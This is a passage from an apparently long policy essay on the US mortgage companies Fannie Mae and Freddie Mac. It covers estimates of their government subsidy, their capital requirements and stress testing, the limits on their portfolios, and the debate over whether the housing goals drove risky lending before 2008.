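(funding advantage × debt) + (excess guarantee fee × securities) + exemptions − (cut in mortgage rates × mortgages bought)

Passmore starts with the companies owing $1.4 trillion and guaranteeing $1.6 trillion of securities held by others. The funding advantage of 0.40 per cent is worth $5.6 billion, and an excess fee of 0.03 per cent is worth $0.5 billion. The exemptions add about $0.9 billion. Cutting rates by 0.066 percentage points on $2.9 trillion of mortgages costs the companies $1.9 billion, which leaves about $5.1 billion before tax. Passmore ran 1,998 simulations of these gains over 25 years, varying the growth and interest rates, and discounted the results.

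The median subsidy was $149 billion. Shareholders kept $79 billion after tax, homeowners received $33 billion, and most of the remainder went back to taxpayers through higher tax receipts. The shareholders' part was about 66 per cent of the companies' market value, with a range of 44 to 89 per cent. The companies would not necessarily lose that much value if the guarantee ended, because they could reorganise. Passmore expected that fully private versions would still buy mortgages but sell many more of them on as securities, shrinking their portfolios to between 30 and 60 per cent of their actual size.

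CBO and Passmore agree closely on the debt advantage but disagree about mortgage rates. If CBO's rate cut of 0.25 points replaced Passmore's 0.066 in the one-year sum, the cut would cost $7.3 billion and shareholders would gain nothing. CBO avoids this result because it counts the lower yield that investors accept on mortgage-backed securities as part of the subsidy, while Passmore counts only the fee income that the companies keep. Passmore's lower figure is more believable because Passmore at least tries to correct for known differences between the loans. But the effect is tiny and hard to measure, and the standard deviation is about half the estimate.

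### Pricing the guarantee as a put option

These studies measure what the companies gained. In *An options-based approach to evaluating the risk of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, Lucas and McDonald (2006) asked what an insurer would charge to provide the same guarantee.

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, whatever it is worth at the time. Creditors with a government guarantee hold something very similar. Suppose a company owes $950 billion in a year's time. If its assets are then worth $1,000 billion, it pays its debts and the guarantee costs nothing. If they are worth $900 billion, creditors in effect sell the assets to the government for $950 billion, and the government loses $50 billion. For a single debt due at time T, the value today is:

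guarantee value = e^(−rT) × E[max(D − A, 0)]

Here D is the debt due, A is the value of the assets on that date, r is the safe interest rate, and E is an average over possible outcomes. The average gives extra weight to bad outcomes, because an insurer wants more than the expected loss for covering losses that occur when the rest of the economy is also in trouble. In Lucas and McDonald's main case, Fannie Mae had a 6.4 per cent chance of default within ten years, which this weighting raised to 15.2 per cent.

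The formula requires the value of the company's assets and how much that value fluctuates. Outsiders cannot see either, so Lucas and McDonald inferred both from the stock market, since shareholders own whatever is left after the debts. At the end of 2004, Fannie Mae's shares were worth $69 billion and its assets about $1,026 billion. Its share price fluctuated by about 30 per cent a year. Because the shares were worth about a fifteenth as much as the assets, this implied that the value of the assets fluctuated by about 2 per cent a year.

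They then simulated 20,000 possible futures in which the companies adjusted their debts over time, their assets became more volatile near insolvency, and a regulator checked on them every quarter. On average, the guarantee was worth $7.9 billion over ten years and $28 billion over 25. But there was a one-in-200 chance that the combined ten-year loss from guaranteeing the two companies would exceed $122 billion.

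The 25-year figure is far below Passmore's $149 billion, partly because the two estimates measure different things. The companies' low interest rates also reflected how easy their bonds were to trade and the special rules for banks that held them. These advantages benefited the companies but are not part of the cost of covering defaults.

*Valuing Government Guarantees* (Lucas and McDonald, 2008) gives another reason why a comparison with ordinary companies' interest rates overstates the cost to the government. A guaranteed company that defaults loses the right to keep borrowing cheaply, so its shareholders will sometimes pay its debts when the owners of an ordinary company would walk away. The published version (Lucas and McDonald, 2010) puts expected losses at 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points a year, worth about $20 billion.

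| Estimate for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | What it counts | Total ($bn) | To mortgage borrowers ($bn) | Kept by the companies ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phaup, for 1995 | One year's savings on all business | 6.5 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Lucas and Phaup, for 2000 | Lifetime savings on the year's new business | 10.6 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Congressional Budget Office, for 2003 | Lifetime savings on the year's new business | 19.6 | 13.4 | 6.2 |
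| Passmore | 25 years of gains on all business | 149 | 33 | 79 after tax |
| Lucas and McDonald | Cost of insuring creditors for 25 years | 28 | Not estimated | Not estimated |

The option method's serious weakness is that it depends on rare events that past data barely record. In the 2006 paper, raising the assumed fluctuation in asset values from about 2 per cent to 3 per cent more than tripled the estimated ten-year cost. Lucas and McDonald thought that distress at the companies was unlikely to be large enough to disrupt financial markets severely, though they warned that bad management of a crisis could make it much worse. According to Lucas (2017), the Treasury had by 2017 paid $187 billion into the two companies and received $58 billion more than that back, but adding up the payments ignores both the delay and the risk that taxpayers bore. One disaster cannot prove that the odds were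 wrong, but a bill well above the one-in-200 loss, so soon after the estimate, suggests that the model made disasters too rare or too small.

### The companies' replies

Fannie Mae preferred a far lower estimate. In a paper it commissioned in 2002, Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that the guarantee would cost the government no more than $200 million. The 2008 crisis showed that this was too low. Lucas and McDonald attribute much of the difference between the estimates to the paper's use of interest rates and credit losses since the Second World War, a fairly calm period. They also remark that few disinterested parties took part in this debate, because the companies paid for many of the studies with low figures and economists at federal institutions wrote the ones with high figures. But Deborah Lucas co-wrote CBO's 2001 and 2004 studies as well as the option papers,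 so the choice of method clearly makes a large difference even when the economist is the same.

The companies also argued that they lowered the rate on every conforming mortgage, including those they never bought, and that home buyers therefore gained much more than CBO had estimated. Fannie Mae calculated that this added between $3.7 billion and $6.6 billion a year to the benefit. Passmore rejected the argument, saying that a lender who gets a better price for one loan has no reason to cut the rate on another. That seems wrong for identical loans, since a borrower whom one bank overcharges can go to another.

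The companies may well have been right that the saving spread to loans they did not buy. That would benefit borrowers, but it would not reduce how much of the subsidy their shareholders kept. When a bank cuts its rate to match a rival and then keeps the loan, the bank pays for the cut, and Fannie Mae's subsidy is unchanged.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also argued that competition forced them to pass their cost advantage on to borrowers. Lucas and Phaup accept that competition between the two could pass on some of it. But no other company could borrow on the same terms, which limited the competition. Layton reports that from 2002 to 2005 Fannie Mae earned an average of 19.7 per cent a year on its shareholders' money and Freddie Mac 17.9 per cent, against a normal 9 or 10 per cent. Thin capital would have raised those returns even without cheap debt, so they are weaker evidence than they appear,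 but they are still hard to reconcile with the claim that competition left nothing for shareholders.

Two of the companies' other complaints are stronger. They wanted CBO to subtract the federal tax on their gains, as Passmore did in estimating what shareholders kept. They also disputed CBO's figure for mortgage-backed securities. Passmore, who was no ally of theirs, also found CBO's reasoning on that point suspect, because the gap between private and enterprise yields does not directly measure what the companies earn.

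### What to measure before granting a privilege

Much of this argument arose because nobody had properly recorded what borrowers paid with and without the companies, so researchers used the loan-limit comparison instead. A drafter can make a better comparison possible by recording the prices that intended beneficiaries pay before the privilege starts, along with whatever else affects those prices. For mortgages, that would mean each borrower's credit history, down payment and lender, and whether the lender later sold the loan. Introducing the privilege in some regions before others would help even more, because similar borrowers would then face different conditions for reasons unrelated to their finances.

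The charter should also require the company to publish what outsiders need to estimate its funding advantage: the rate on each new bond, the effective term of its debt after swaps, and a yearly credit rating that assumes no government help. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not disclose enough about their swaps for CBO to calculate the effective term. They did not report, even to their regulator, how their losses would accelerate if interest rates moved a long way. CBO also had to leave Freddie Mac's state and local tax exemption out of its total for 2003 because the company had not published its results.

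A legislature needs separate figures for the cost of insuring creditors and for the company's gain. The insurance cost belongs in the budget. For decades the budget omitted the costs and risks of the guarantee, which made them harder for policymakers to assess and control, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and the Federal Role in the Secondary Mortgage Market*. CBO began to record the cost after the government took over the companies. Its report *The Budgetary Impact of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* estimates a cost of $53 billion for the new guarantees the companies would issue from 2011 to 2020. An independent office could make the same estimate before legislators vote on a charter and give a range that includes a very bad year.

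The company's gain matters when deciding whether to use a company at all. Shareholders kept more than two dollars for every dollar that reached a homeowner by Passmore's estimate, and about 50 to 60 cents by CBO's. Even the lower figure is a high cost for delivering the benefit, and a drafter should compare it with the cost of paying borrowers the same benefit directly before the charter passes.

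## Setting capital requirements and limits on activities

Cheap debt is worth more to a company that can borrow more, so the value of the guarantee to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac depended partly on their capital requirement. A capital requirement is the minimum share of its assets or the guarantees it issues that a firm must back with shareholders' money. A higher requirement limits borrowing and also protects taxpayers, because shareholders absorb more losses before the firm needs a rescue.

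### The 1992 minimums

In 1992 Congress required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to hold capital of 2.50 per cent against the mortgages they kept and 0.45 per cent against the mortgages they had guaranteed and sold to investors. Banks at the time had to hold 4 per cent against home mortgages, half the general standard of 8 per cent set by the international Basel accord of 1988.

Banks needed less capital to hold Fannie Mae's securities than to hold mortgages, so the capital behind a group of loans depended on who held them and in what form.

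| Who holds $100 million of mortgages | Required capital |
|---|---|
| A bank keeps the loans | $4 million |
| Fannie Mae buys and keeps the loans | $2.5 million |
| Fannie Mae guarantees the loans and a bank holds the securities | $2.05 million ($0.45 million at Fannie Mae, $1.6 million at the bank) |
| Fannie Mae guarantees the loans and a pension fund holds the securities | $0.45 million |

A bank could roughly halve the total capital behind its mortgages by swapping them for securities backed by the same mortgages, even though the borrowers were just as likely to default.

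In *Statement of Franklin D. Raines* (2004), Fannie Mae's chief executive defended the rules to a Senate committee by arguing that the company invested almost entirely in home mortgages, which are safer than the business loans and credit card debt that banks hold. That is true, but the banks' 4 per cent was already the reduced rate for home mortgages. It also covered only credit risk, which Fannie Mae kept on every loan it guaranteed. Spreading loans across the country might justify somewhat less than 4 per cent, but it is hard to see how it justifies 0.45 per cent, about a ninth as much. Layton, in the Furman Center account, calls the lower figure a giant policy mistake and suggests that accounting may have contributed to it, since the companies left guaranteed securities off their balance sheets.

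The figures for 2005 show how thin the required cushion was. The companies held almost $1.6 trillion in their portfolios and had guaranteed another $2.57 trillion:

2.50% × $1,600 billion = $40.0 billion  
0.45% × $2,570 billion = $11.6 billion  
Total = $51.6 billion

Losses of about 1.2 per cent on the combined $4.17 trillion would have used up this capital. The companies would have needed $167 billion under the banks' 4 per cent requirement.

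Layton warns that the total may count some mortgages twice, because the companies held many of their own securities, but also describes the $2.57 trillion as securities owned by third parties, which would mean there is no overlap. Even if $500 billion of securities were in both figures, the loss needed to exhaust the minimum would rise only to 1.3 per cent.

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) shows that both companies also reported more capital than the minimum in every quarter from mid-2002 to mid-2008. Part of this surplus was compulsory by 2005, because their regulator, OFHEO, had added a temporary 30 per cent surcharge after accounting problems at each company. The surcharge raised the 2005 requirement to about $67 billion, or 1.6 per cent of the mortgages. OFHEO cut it to 20 per cent in early 2008, when house prices were already falling. Fannie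 Mae's corrected accounts later showed that it had been below the minimum in 2002 and 2003, despite the surpluses it had reported.

Between 2008 and 2010 the companies' capital eroded by $232 billion, according to Frame and colleagues. That was about 4.5 per cent of the $5.2 trillion of mortgages they held or guaranteed in mid-2008. Even the banks' standard would have required only $208 billion, slightly too little to cover the erosion.

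### How thin capital multiplied the gain from cheap debt

Suppose a company buys $100 of mortgages that yield 5.75 per cent. If we ignore tax, hedging and overheads, its shareholders earn:

return on equity = yield + (yield − borrowing rate) × (debt ÷ equity)

With $4 of capital, the company borrows the other $96, or $24 for each dollar of equity. If it pays 5.4 per cent on this debt, it makes 0.35 points on each borrowed dollar, and the return on equity is 5.75 + 0.35 × 24, or about 14 per cent. Now suppose that expected government support cuts its borrowing rate to 5 per cent, and that the law lets it hold only $2.50 of capital:

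| Capital behind $100 of mortgages | Return on equity, borrowing at 5.4% | Return on equity, borrowing at 5.0% |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 14.2% | 23.8% |
| $2.50 | 19.4% | 35.0% |

The same 0.4-point funding advantage adds 9.6 percentage points to the return with $4 of capital, and 15.6 points with $2.50. An ordinary company could not earn the 19.4 per cent, because creditors would want more than 5.4 per cent to lend to a firm with so little capital. The higher return also comes with a greater risk of failure. A 3 per cent fall in the value of the mortgages would make the company with $2.50 of capital insolvent, but not the one with $4.

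Greenspan said in 2005 that the companies' returns had often exceeded 30 per cent a year, compared with about 15 per cent for large competitors with similar assets. Layton gives much lower averages for the companies, of 18 to 20 per cent for 2002 to 2005.

Layton also estimates that the low capital requirements were worth $2.2 billion on the portfolios and $9.1 billion on the guarantees in 2005. The calculation assumes that shareholders expect a return of 15 per cent a year and debt costs 5 per cent, so every dollar of capital the companies did not need saved them ten cents a year. This probably overstates the gain, because shares in a company with more capital are less risky and investors should accept a return below 15 per cent.

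### Why the portfolios grew

The two companies' retained portfolios grew from $136 billion in 1990 to $1.6 trillion in 2003, according to *Limiting Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's Portfolio Size* (Weiss 2005), a report for Congress. The usual explanation is that portfolios were more profitable than guarantees. *Problems at Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae* (2003), a policy paper, gives an average guarantee fee of 0.19 per cent. Fannie Mae's portfolio earned a spread of 1.04 per cent over its borrowing costs in 2001, more than five times that fee.

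The portfolio business brought in more per dollar of mortgages than the guarantee business, but it also required more than five times as much capital. Each dollar of required capital brought in about 42 cents a year in either business, before expenses (0.19 ÷ 0.45 for guarantees and 1.04 ÷ 2.50 for the portfolio). A better return on capital therefore does not explain the portfolio's growth very well. A more likely reason is that the companies could sell only a limited number of new guarantees. They already bought most of the loans that met their standards, so the guarantee business could grow only about as fast as the mortgage market. A portfolio could grow much faster because the companies could also buy existing securities, including their own.

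Freddie Mac's change of strategy supports the view that the two companies held large portfolios for profit. In 1989, the year Congress made Freddie Mac a shareholder-owned company, its chief executive told Congress that a large portfolio was inconsistent with safe operation and with a steady supply of affordable mortgages. In its 1993 annual report, the company said it was trying to increase its portfolio faster than mortgage debt was growing, in order to meet its earnings objective. Greenspan quoted both statements in 2005 to argue that profit was the reason for the portfolios. The change of ownership doesn't prove that shareholders caused the change of strategy.

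By 2001 the companies held 33 per cent of the mortgage-backed securities they had issued, up from about 2 per cent in 1991. If Fannie Mae guarantees a $1 million security and sells it to a pension fund, the company earns about $1,900 a year and needs $4,500 of capital. Fannie Mae bears the credit risk and the pension fund bears the interest-rate risk.

Fannie Mae then buys the security back with $25,000 of capital and $975,000 of new debt. At the 2001 spread it earns about $10,400 a year, but it also bears the interest-rate risk it had sold to the pension fund. The families whose mortgages are in the pool already had their loans, so the purchase doesn't directly finance any new homes. It could help borrowers only by raising the price of mortgage securities, which would lower mortgage rates.

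The companies hedged most of this risk with derivatives, contracts whose value moves with interest rates. The face value of their derivatives rose from $72 billion in 1993 to $1.6 trillion in 2001. Face value greatly exaggerates the money at risk, but it gives an idea of how much trading the companies had to do. Because homeowners can refinance whenever they like, a hedge that fits the portfolio today may not fit after rates move, so the companies had to keep adjusting their hedges. As the companies grew, fewer firms were large enough to take the other side of their trades.

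### The argument over a portfolio limit

In February 2004 Greenspan asked the Senate Banking Committee to limit the companies' debt. He had no complaint about how they had managed their risks so far and saw no immediate danger. But he argued that creditors did not restrain the companies and that interest-rate risk was building up in two firms with little capital, so the financial system depended on their risk managers doing "everything just right". Selling the securities would spread the same risk among many investors with different views and ways of hedging.

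Greenspan also wanted a stronger regulator, but thought that this alone might make things worse. Investors could take closer supervision as another sign that the government stood behind the companies' debt, which would let them borrow even more cheaply. A limit on debt avoids this problem because it works regardless of what investors believe.

In 2004 Greenspan proposed tying each company's debt to the amount of its mortgage securities that other investors held, but he did not give a ratio. If Congress had allowed $1 of debt for every $5 of these securities, the $2.57 trillion held in 2005 would have supported about $514 billion of debt, less than a third of the debt needed to fund the companies' portfolios. To borrow more, a company would first have had to sell more securities. GlobeSt's *Fannie and Freddie Back Regulator* (2005) reports that by April 2005 Greenspan was recommending a simpler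 limit of $200 billion on each portfolio.

Fannie Mae immediately attacked the evidence. One of its executives said in GlobeSt's *Fed Chair Calls for Big Changes at Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae* (2004) that Greenspan had relied on an unfinished paper by a Federal Reserve staff member, who had himself called the data inadequate. The paper was Passmore's study of the subsidy. The criticism was fair about the size of the subsidy, but the case for a limit rested mainly on the concentration of risk, which did not depend on Passmore's numbers.

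Raines elaborated the next day, telling the Senate committee that if the law forced Fannie Mae to hold more capital against the same risks, it would buy fewer mortgages and mortgage rates would rise. He cited a 2002 study that found the company's purchases lowered mortgage rates over 30 per cent more than guarantees did. He also warned that if Fannie Mae shrank, banks and thrifts would take on much of the risk, and they fund themselves with short-term deposits that the government explicitly insures.

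Greenspan replied to several of these points in 2005. Mortgage rates had not fallen relative to Treasury rates as the portfolios grew from 1995 to 2003, and the gap had narrowed over the previous year, when the portfolios stopped growing. About 80 per cent of new mortgages had fixed rates in 1992, when the portfolios were small, compared with 66 per cent in 2004. Many other things changed in those years, so these comparisons are weak evidence that the portfolios had no effect, but they make it hard to believe that fixed-rate mortgages depended on the portfolios. Greenspan also noted that the biggest banks had to hold at least twice as much capital as the companies did.

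The companies' best argument was that they could help in an emergency. Raines told investors that Fannie Mae could buy mortgages when others no longer wanted them, as National Mortgage News' *Raines* reports. Greenspan objected that a company which sells one mortgage security to buy another adds nothing to demand. That is correct, but in a panic Fannie Mae could borrow new money to buy mortgages, because investors who were fleeing risk still wanted its bonds.

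Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac do not need portfolios of $700 billion or $900 billion in normal times to be able to expand them in an emergency. They need room to grow, and a company that has already borrowed heavily has less of it. James Lockhart, then head of OFHEO, took roughly this position. National Mortgage News' *Lockhart* reports that he wanted much smaller portfolios that could grow in an emergency. A charter could set a low ordinary limit that the regulator may raise for a fixed period.

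Some also worried about the practical effects of shrinking existing portfolios. National Mortgage News' *Warning Issued on Cutting GSE Portfolios* quotes the regulator of the Federal Home Loan Banks, who agreed that the portfolios were far larger than necessary but thought that narrow charters would make it very hard for the companies to replace the income from them. Fannie Mae's next chief executive, Daniel Mudd, claimed that the Senate's bill, read literally, could cut its portfolio from $730 billion to as little as $10 billion. An analyst quoted in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Mudd Gives Stark View of S. 190 Portfolio Cut* thought such a large cut very unlikely. Forced sales were probably unnecessary in any case, because families who moved or refinanced paid off about a quarter of the portfolios each year.

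The Cato Institute's *Reining in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* compares three alternatives to a limit for controlling the risk: higher capital requirements, a more accurate stress test and a fee on the companies' debt. A fee would have reduced the companies' incentive to borrow while still letting them hold mortgages that were worth the cost.

Congress did not pass the limit in 2005, and the limit probably would not have prevented the failure in 2008. Frame and colleagues attribute $181 billion of the $232 billion in lost capital to guarantees on single-family mortgages, the business that Greenspan wanted the companies to expand. A limit would have left the companies with much less debt to refinance during the panic. But the critics concentrated on interest-rate risk, and the larger danger was credit risk on guarantees backed by capital of only 0.45 per cent.

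### The stress test that missed the crash

In addition to the fixed minimums, the 1992 law directed OFHEO to set a risk-based requirement using a stress test, a calculation of how much a company would lose in a severe downturn. OFHEO took almost ten years to design the test, which came into force in 2002.

The test assumed that the ten-year Treasury rate rose or fell by up to six percentage points over a year and stayed there for nine more years. OFHEO based the default assumptions on the worst regional losses it could find, which were on loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma. A statistical model predicted how many of each company's mortgages would default or pay off early. Each company needed enough capital to stay solvent for all ten years, plus another 30 per cent of that amount to cover management and operational failures.

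The stress test had advantages over a fixed percentage. A flat minimum requires the same capital whether or not a company hedges, whereas the stress test's requirement for interest-rate risk ranged, according to Raines, from 1 per cent for a carefully matched portfolio to 10 per cent for one financed with much shorter-term debt. The test's scenario also looked severe. Raines cited a 1999 study which found that the thrift industry would have run out of capital between the fifth and seventh years.

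In their 2002 paper for Fannie Mae, Stiglitz and the two Orszags put the probability of such a scenario at less than one in 500,000 and concluded that the risk of default was "effectively zero" for a company with enough capital to pass. Raines told the senators that an asteroid discovered in 1999 had the same odds of hitting the Earth.

The conclusion follows only if the model predicts losses correctly. Suppose a model predicts that a company will lose $20 billion in a terrible recession, and the company holds $25 billion in capital. If its borrowers are much more likely to default than the model assumes, it may lose $30 billion even in an ordinary recession, so it isn't safe however rare terrible recessions are.

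Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the model that covered thirty-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about 75 per cent of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated it from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. Even with the true path of house prices and interest rates as inputs, the model predicted at the end of 2007 that about 0.5 per cent of these mortgages would default within two years, while the actual figure was about 2 per cent.

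Re-estimating the same model every quarter would have roughly halved its errors after 2006. One reason is that small down payments had become much riskier. In the older data, borrowers with less than 10 per cent down were about four times as likely to default as those with more than 40 per cent down. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. Adding local unemployment and county house prices improved the forecasts further, but credit scores made little difference.

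The errors lowered the capital requirement. When the government took over the companies in September 2008, OFHEO's model implied that they needed capital of 0.51 per cent against these mortgages. The updated model gives 1.7 per cent, and the version with additional variables gives about 3.7 per cent.

The house-price scenario was also too mild. It assumed prices would rise by 2 per cent over the first two and a half years, when new mortgages are especially likely to default, before eventually falling by 11 per cent. Prices in fact fell by 18 per cent. With the actual price path and the best version of the model, the test would have shown a capital shortage in the second half of 2006, about two years before the takeover.

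But even this improved test would have found almost nothing wrong before 2006. Taken literally, it implies that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues do not find plausible. The test would have missed these losses because it covered only loans already on the books. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not include them. In 2002, GAO had advised against adding future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative.

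OFHEO left the model alone partly because it was hard to change. The law required OFHEO to publish enough detail for anyone to reproduce the test, and it published every equation and parameter, so any significant change meant a new round of public rule-making. Publication also let the companies see exactly which risks the model missed. Frame and colleagues add that a weak and underfunded regulator had good reason to avoid changes that would upset the companies. Publishing a model has benefits, but a legislature that requires it should also require regular updates, so that the regulator doesn't have to confront the companies over each one.

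Even a better test would have increased the capital requirement very suddenly. The companies would have had to raise a great deal of capital, or cut their lending, just as the housing market turned. This is a strong argument for having a substantial fixed minimum alongside the test, because companies build up that capital in good years without anyone having to predict a crash.

### The rules since 2008

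FHFA suspended the old capital requirements when it took control of the companies. As a condition of its support, the Treasury finally limited their portfolios. Each company had to shrink its portfolio over ten years to $250 billion, a limit later lowered to $225 billion, and FHFA ordered further cuts. Layton put each portfolio at just under $100 billion in about 2025, roughly one-eighth of its peak. Because the timetable was slow, the companies did not have to sell into a damaged market.

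New capital rules took longer. In 2018 FHFA proposed a framework that, in its revised form, would have required about $180 billion of capital, compared with the $25 billion to $30 billion that the 1992 rules would have required by then. FHFA never adopted that version, and in 2020, under a different director, it issued the Enterprise Regulatory Capital Framework, which required more than $300 billion, an amount critics called excessive.

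The investor Bill Ackman has proposed lowering the capital requirement to 2.5 per cent, from the 4.25 per cent he calculates under the 2020 rule. On the roughly $7.7 trillion of assets that Layton's figures imply, the requirement would fall from about $330 billion to $190 billion, so the companies could reach full capital and leave government control sooner. Borrowers might also gain. If each dollar of capital costs the companies ten cents a year more than debt, as Layton assumes, the cut would save up to 0.175 per cent of each mortgage a year, or $525 on a $300,000 loan. Borrowers would save that much only if the companies passed on the full amount, and shareholders would also profit from an earlier exit.

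Ackman's figure of 2.5 per cent would not have covered the losses after 2008, which came to about 4.5 per cent of the companies' mortgages. This comparison is too harsh if loans as bad as those of 2006 and 2007 are unlikely to return, but people would have said the same about the Oklahoma loans of 1983. Layton points out that Ackman's figure is also about a quarter below FHFA's more moderate 2018 proposal, and worries that any cut meant to help homeownership will lead to others.

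Some people also want to let the companies build up large portfolios again, so that the profits can hold down guarantee fees. Layton opposes this because nothing would ensure that the profits went to borrowers. He would keep the portfolio limits but express them as a percentage of assets, so that they could grow with the companies.

A later administration could relax these protections, because the portfolio limits come from a contract with the Treasury and the capital rule comes from a regulator. Layton would prefer to have them in law. But the 1992 minimums were in law, and OFHEO had no power to raise them permanently when they proved too low. Raines wanted to keep it that way, arguing that only Congress should decide how much capital the companies provided to the mortgage market. A charter can avoid both problems by setting a minimum that the regulator may raise at its discretion but may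 not lower without a vote in the legislature.

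## Defining the public mission, and the dispute over what drove the bad loans

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held too little capital to survive many bad loans, but they took on a great many between 2004 and 2007. Whether Congress pushed them into it is still disputed. The dispute centres on the housing goals, yearly targets set under a 1992 law for the share of the companies' purchases that had to serve lower-income borrowers and underserved areas.

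### From a broad duty to three targets

The law gave the companies a duty to help finance affordable housing for low- and moderate-income families "while maintaining a strong financial condition and a reasonable economic return", as FHFA quotes it. These aims can conflict, and the law did not rank them, so a manager could cite it to justify either buying or refusing a risky loan to a poor family.

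Congress also wanted numerical targets because the companies had lagged behind other lenders in affordable housing, according to FHFA's *The Housing Goals of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2010). The housing department, HUD, had set goals for Fannie Mae in 1978, but Moulton writes in *The 1992 GSE Act and Loan Application Outcomes* that they had no regulatory force. HUD's early goals were also poorly targeted because they relied on the price of the house and whether it was in a central city. Well-off people also buy cheap houses, and many poor neighbourhoods lie outside central cities.

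Under the 1992 law HUD wrote three goals based on income and location:

- The low- and moderate-income goal covered households earning no more than the median for their metropolitan area.
- The special affordable goal covered households earning no more than 60 per cent of that median, or no more than 80 per cent if they lived in a low-income neighbourhood.
- The underserved areas goal covered homes in neighbourhoods where the median income was at most 90 per cent of the area's. The limit was 120 per cent if minorities made up at least 30 per cent of residents.

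*Did Affordable Housing Legislation Contribute to the Subprime Securities Boom?* (Ghent, Hernández-Murillo and Owyang, 2012) lists the targets alongside the companies' results. Each cell below gives the target, then Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's results in brackets, all in per cent.

| Year | Low- and moderate-income | Special affordable | Underserved areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 40 (46, 41) | 12 (15, 14) | 21 (28, 25) |
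| 2000 | 42 (50, 50) | 14 (19, 21) | 24 (31, 29) |
| 2001 | 50 (52, 53) | 20 (22, 23) | 31 (33, 32) |
| 2005 | 52 (55, 54) | 22 (26, 24) | 37 (44, 41) |
| 2007 | 55 (56, 56) | 25 (27, 26) | 38 (40, 43) |
| 2008 | 56 (54, 52) | 27 (26, 23) | 39 (42, 39) |

Most of the rise in the underserved areas target from 31 to 37 per cent was probably due to a change in measurement. HUD began classifying neighbourhoods with newer census data in 2005, and in its announcement it put the old target at 36 per cent on that basis.

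The companies met the targets in nearly every year before 2008, often exceeding them, which suggests that the goals did not constrain them much. They also reached 50 per cent on the low- and moderate-income goal a year before HUD required it. But Bhutta (2009), in *GSE Activity and Mortgage Supply in Lower-Income and Minority Neighborhoods*, cautions that they may have bought more in anticipation of a higher target, or kept a margin to avoid missing the target. By 2007 the margin on the low- and moderate-income goal was down to one percentage point.

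HUD based the targets largely on its estimate of the share of eligible loans that would qualify. For 2001 to 2003, it estimated that 50 to 55 per cent would meet the low- and moderate-income definition, and it set the target at 50 per cent. ALTA's *Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Met 2003 Affordable Housing Goals* (2004) reports that HUD's secretary, Alphonso Jackson, still thought the companies were following the market. He wanted the next targets to make them serve lower-income families at least as much as ordinary lenders did.

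The formal penalty for missing a target was light, since the company only had to explain itself to HUD or file a plan to improve. Bhutta suggests that bad publicity and the eventual loss of support in Congress may have mattered more.

### How a purchase counted

The goals were based on the number of homes a company financed rather than the dollars it lent. The 2006 low- and moderate-income target was 53 per cent of all the dwelling units a company financed, according to a copy of the federal rule on CustomsMobile. A mortgage on a building with 100 low-rent flats could add 100 homes to the count, while a family's house added one. The same home could also count towards several goals, according to HUD. From 2005 the rule added separate targets for home-purchase loans in metropolitan areas, so a company could no longer rely as heavily on flats and refinancing.

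A company can also meet a target expressed as a share by doing less business. Suppose it has financed 1,000 homes, of which 480 count towards a target of 52 per cent. It can finance another 84 homes that count, bringing the total to 564 out of 1,084. Or it can buy 77 fewer ordinary mortgages, which leaves 480 out of 923 and meets the target without helping any more poor families. The companies had told HUD that they might respond partly by cutting purchases that did not count, although their charters required them to stand ready to buy all qualified loans.

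The rule gave partial credit for securities that other firms had issued, so a company that bought a tenth of a pool of mortgages could count a tenth of each qualifying loan in it. HUD checked the companies' counts to some extent. In December 2005 it lowered Freddie Mac's score for 2004 because the company had counted some purchases without approval, though Freddie Mac still passed, according to ALTA's *HUD Issues Final GSE 2004 Housing Goal Results* (2005).

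### What the companies bought from 2004 to 2007

The companies usually accepted loans to borrowers who had sound credit records and had proved their income. During the boom they also accepted many loans with little or no documentation, which the industry called Alt-A. And they bought subprime securities, which Wall Street firms made from loans to people with weak credit.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought $221 billion of private securities in 2005, the peak year, compared with $951 billion of mortgages they bought directly. By then they held more than $350 billion of these securities. Ghent and colleagues estimate the companies' share of the senior slices, which investors considered the safest, at roughly a quarter.

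Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were losing their main business to Wall Street. Lending for private securities grew by about 750 per cent between 2001 and 2005. In one large group of neighbourhoods that Bhutta studied, the companies bought about 45 per cent of new loans that were small enough for them to buy in 2001 and 2002, but about 25 per cent in 2005 and 2006. Some of the later loans were probably too risky for the companies' rules, so these figures overstate the loss of business that they could have kept under their old standards.

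The companies' first credit losses came from private securities, but their guarantees on single-family mortgages cost them far more, as Frame and colleagues found. Mortgages made in 2005 and 2006 accounted for more than half of Fannie Mae's credit losses in the second quarter of 2008. Explaining why the companies failed therefore requires explaining the loans they guaranteed as well as the subprime bonds, which are debated more.

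### The case that the goals forced risky lending

Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, served on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009. He rejected the majority's report and blamed housing policy for the crisis. He argues that Fannie and Freddie had to find more and more borrowers with below-median incomes while other lenders were looking for the same people. In his view, this competition lowered lending standards, fed the housing bubble and filled the financial system with loans that failed when prices fell. *The Role of Government Affordable Housing Policy* (2009), a report by Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee, also traces the bubble to federal intervention.

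Wallison relied on a count of risky mortgages by Edward Pinto, who had been Fannie Mae's chief credit officer in the late 1980s. Wallison (2011), in *Dissent from the Majority Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, gives these totals:

| Who bore the risk | Subprime and Alt-A loans | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 12 million | $1.8 trillion |
| FHA and other federal bodies | 5 million | $0.6 trillion |
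| Lending under the Community Reinvestment Act and HUD programmes | 2.2 million | $0.3 trillion |
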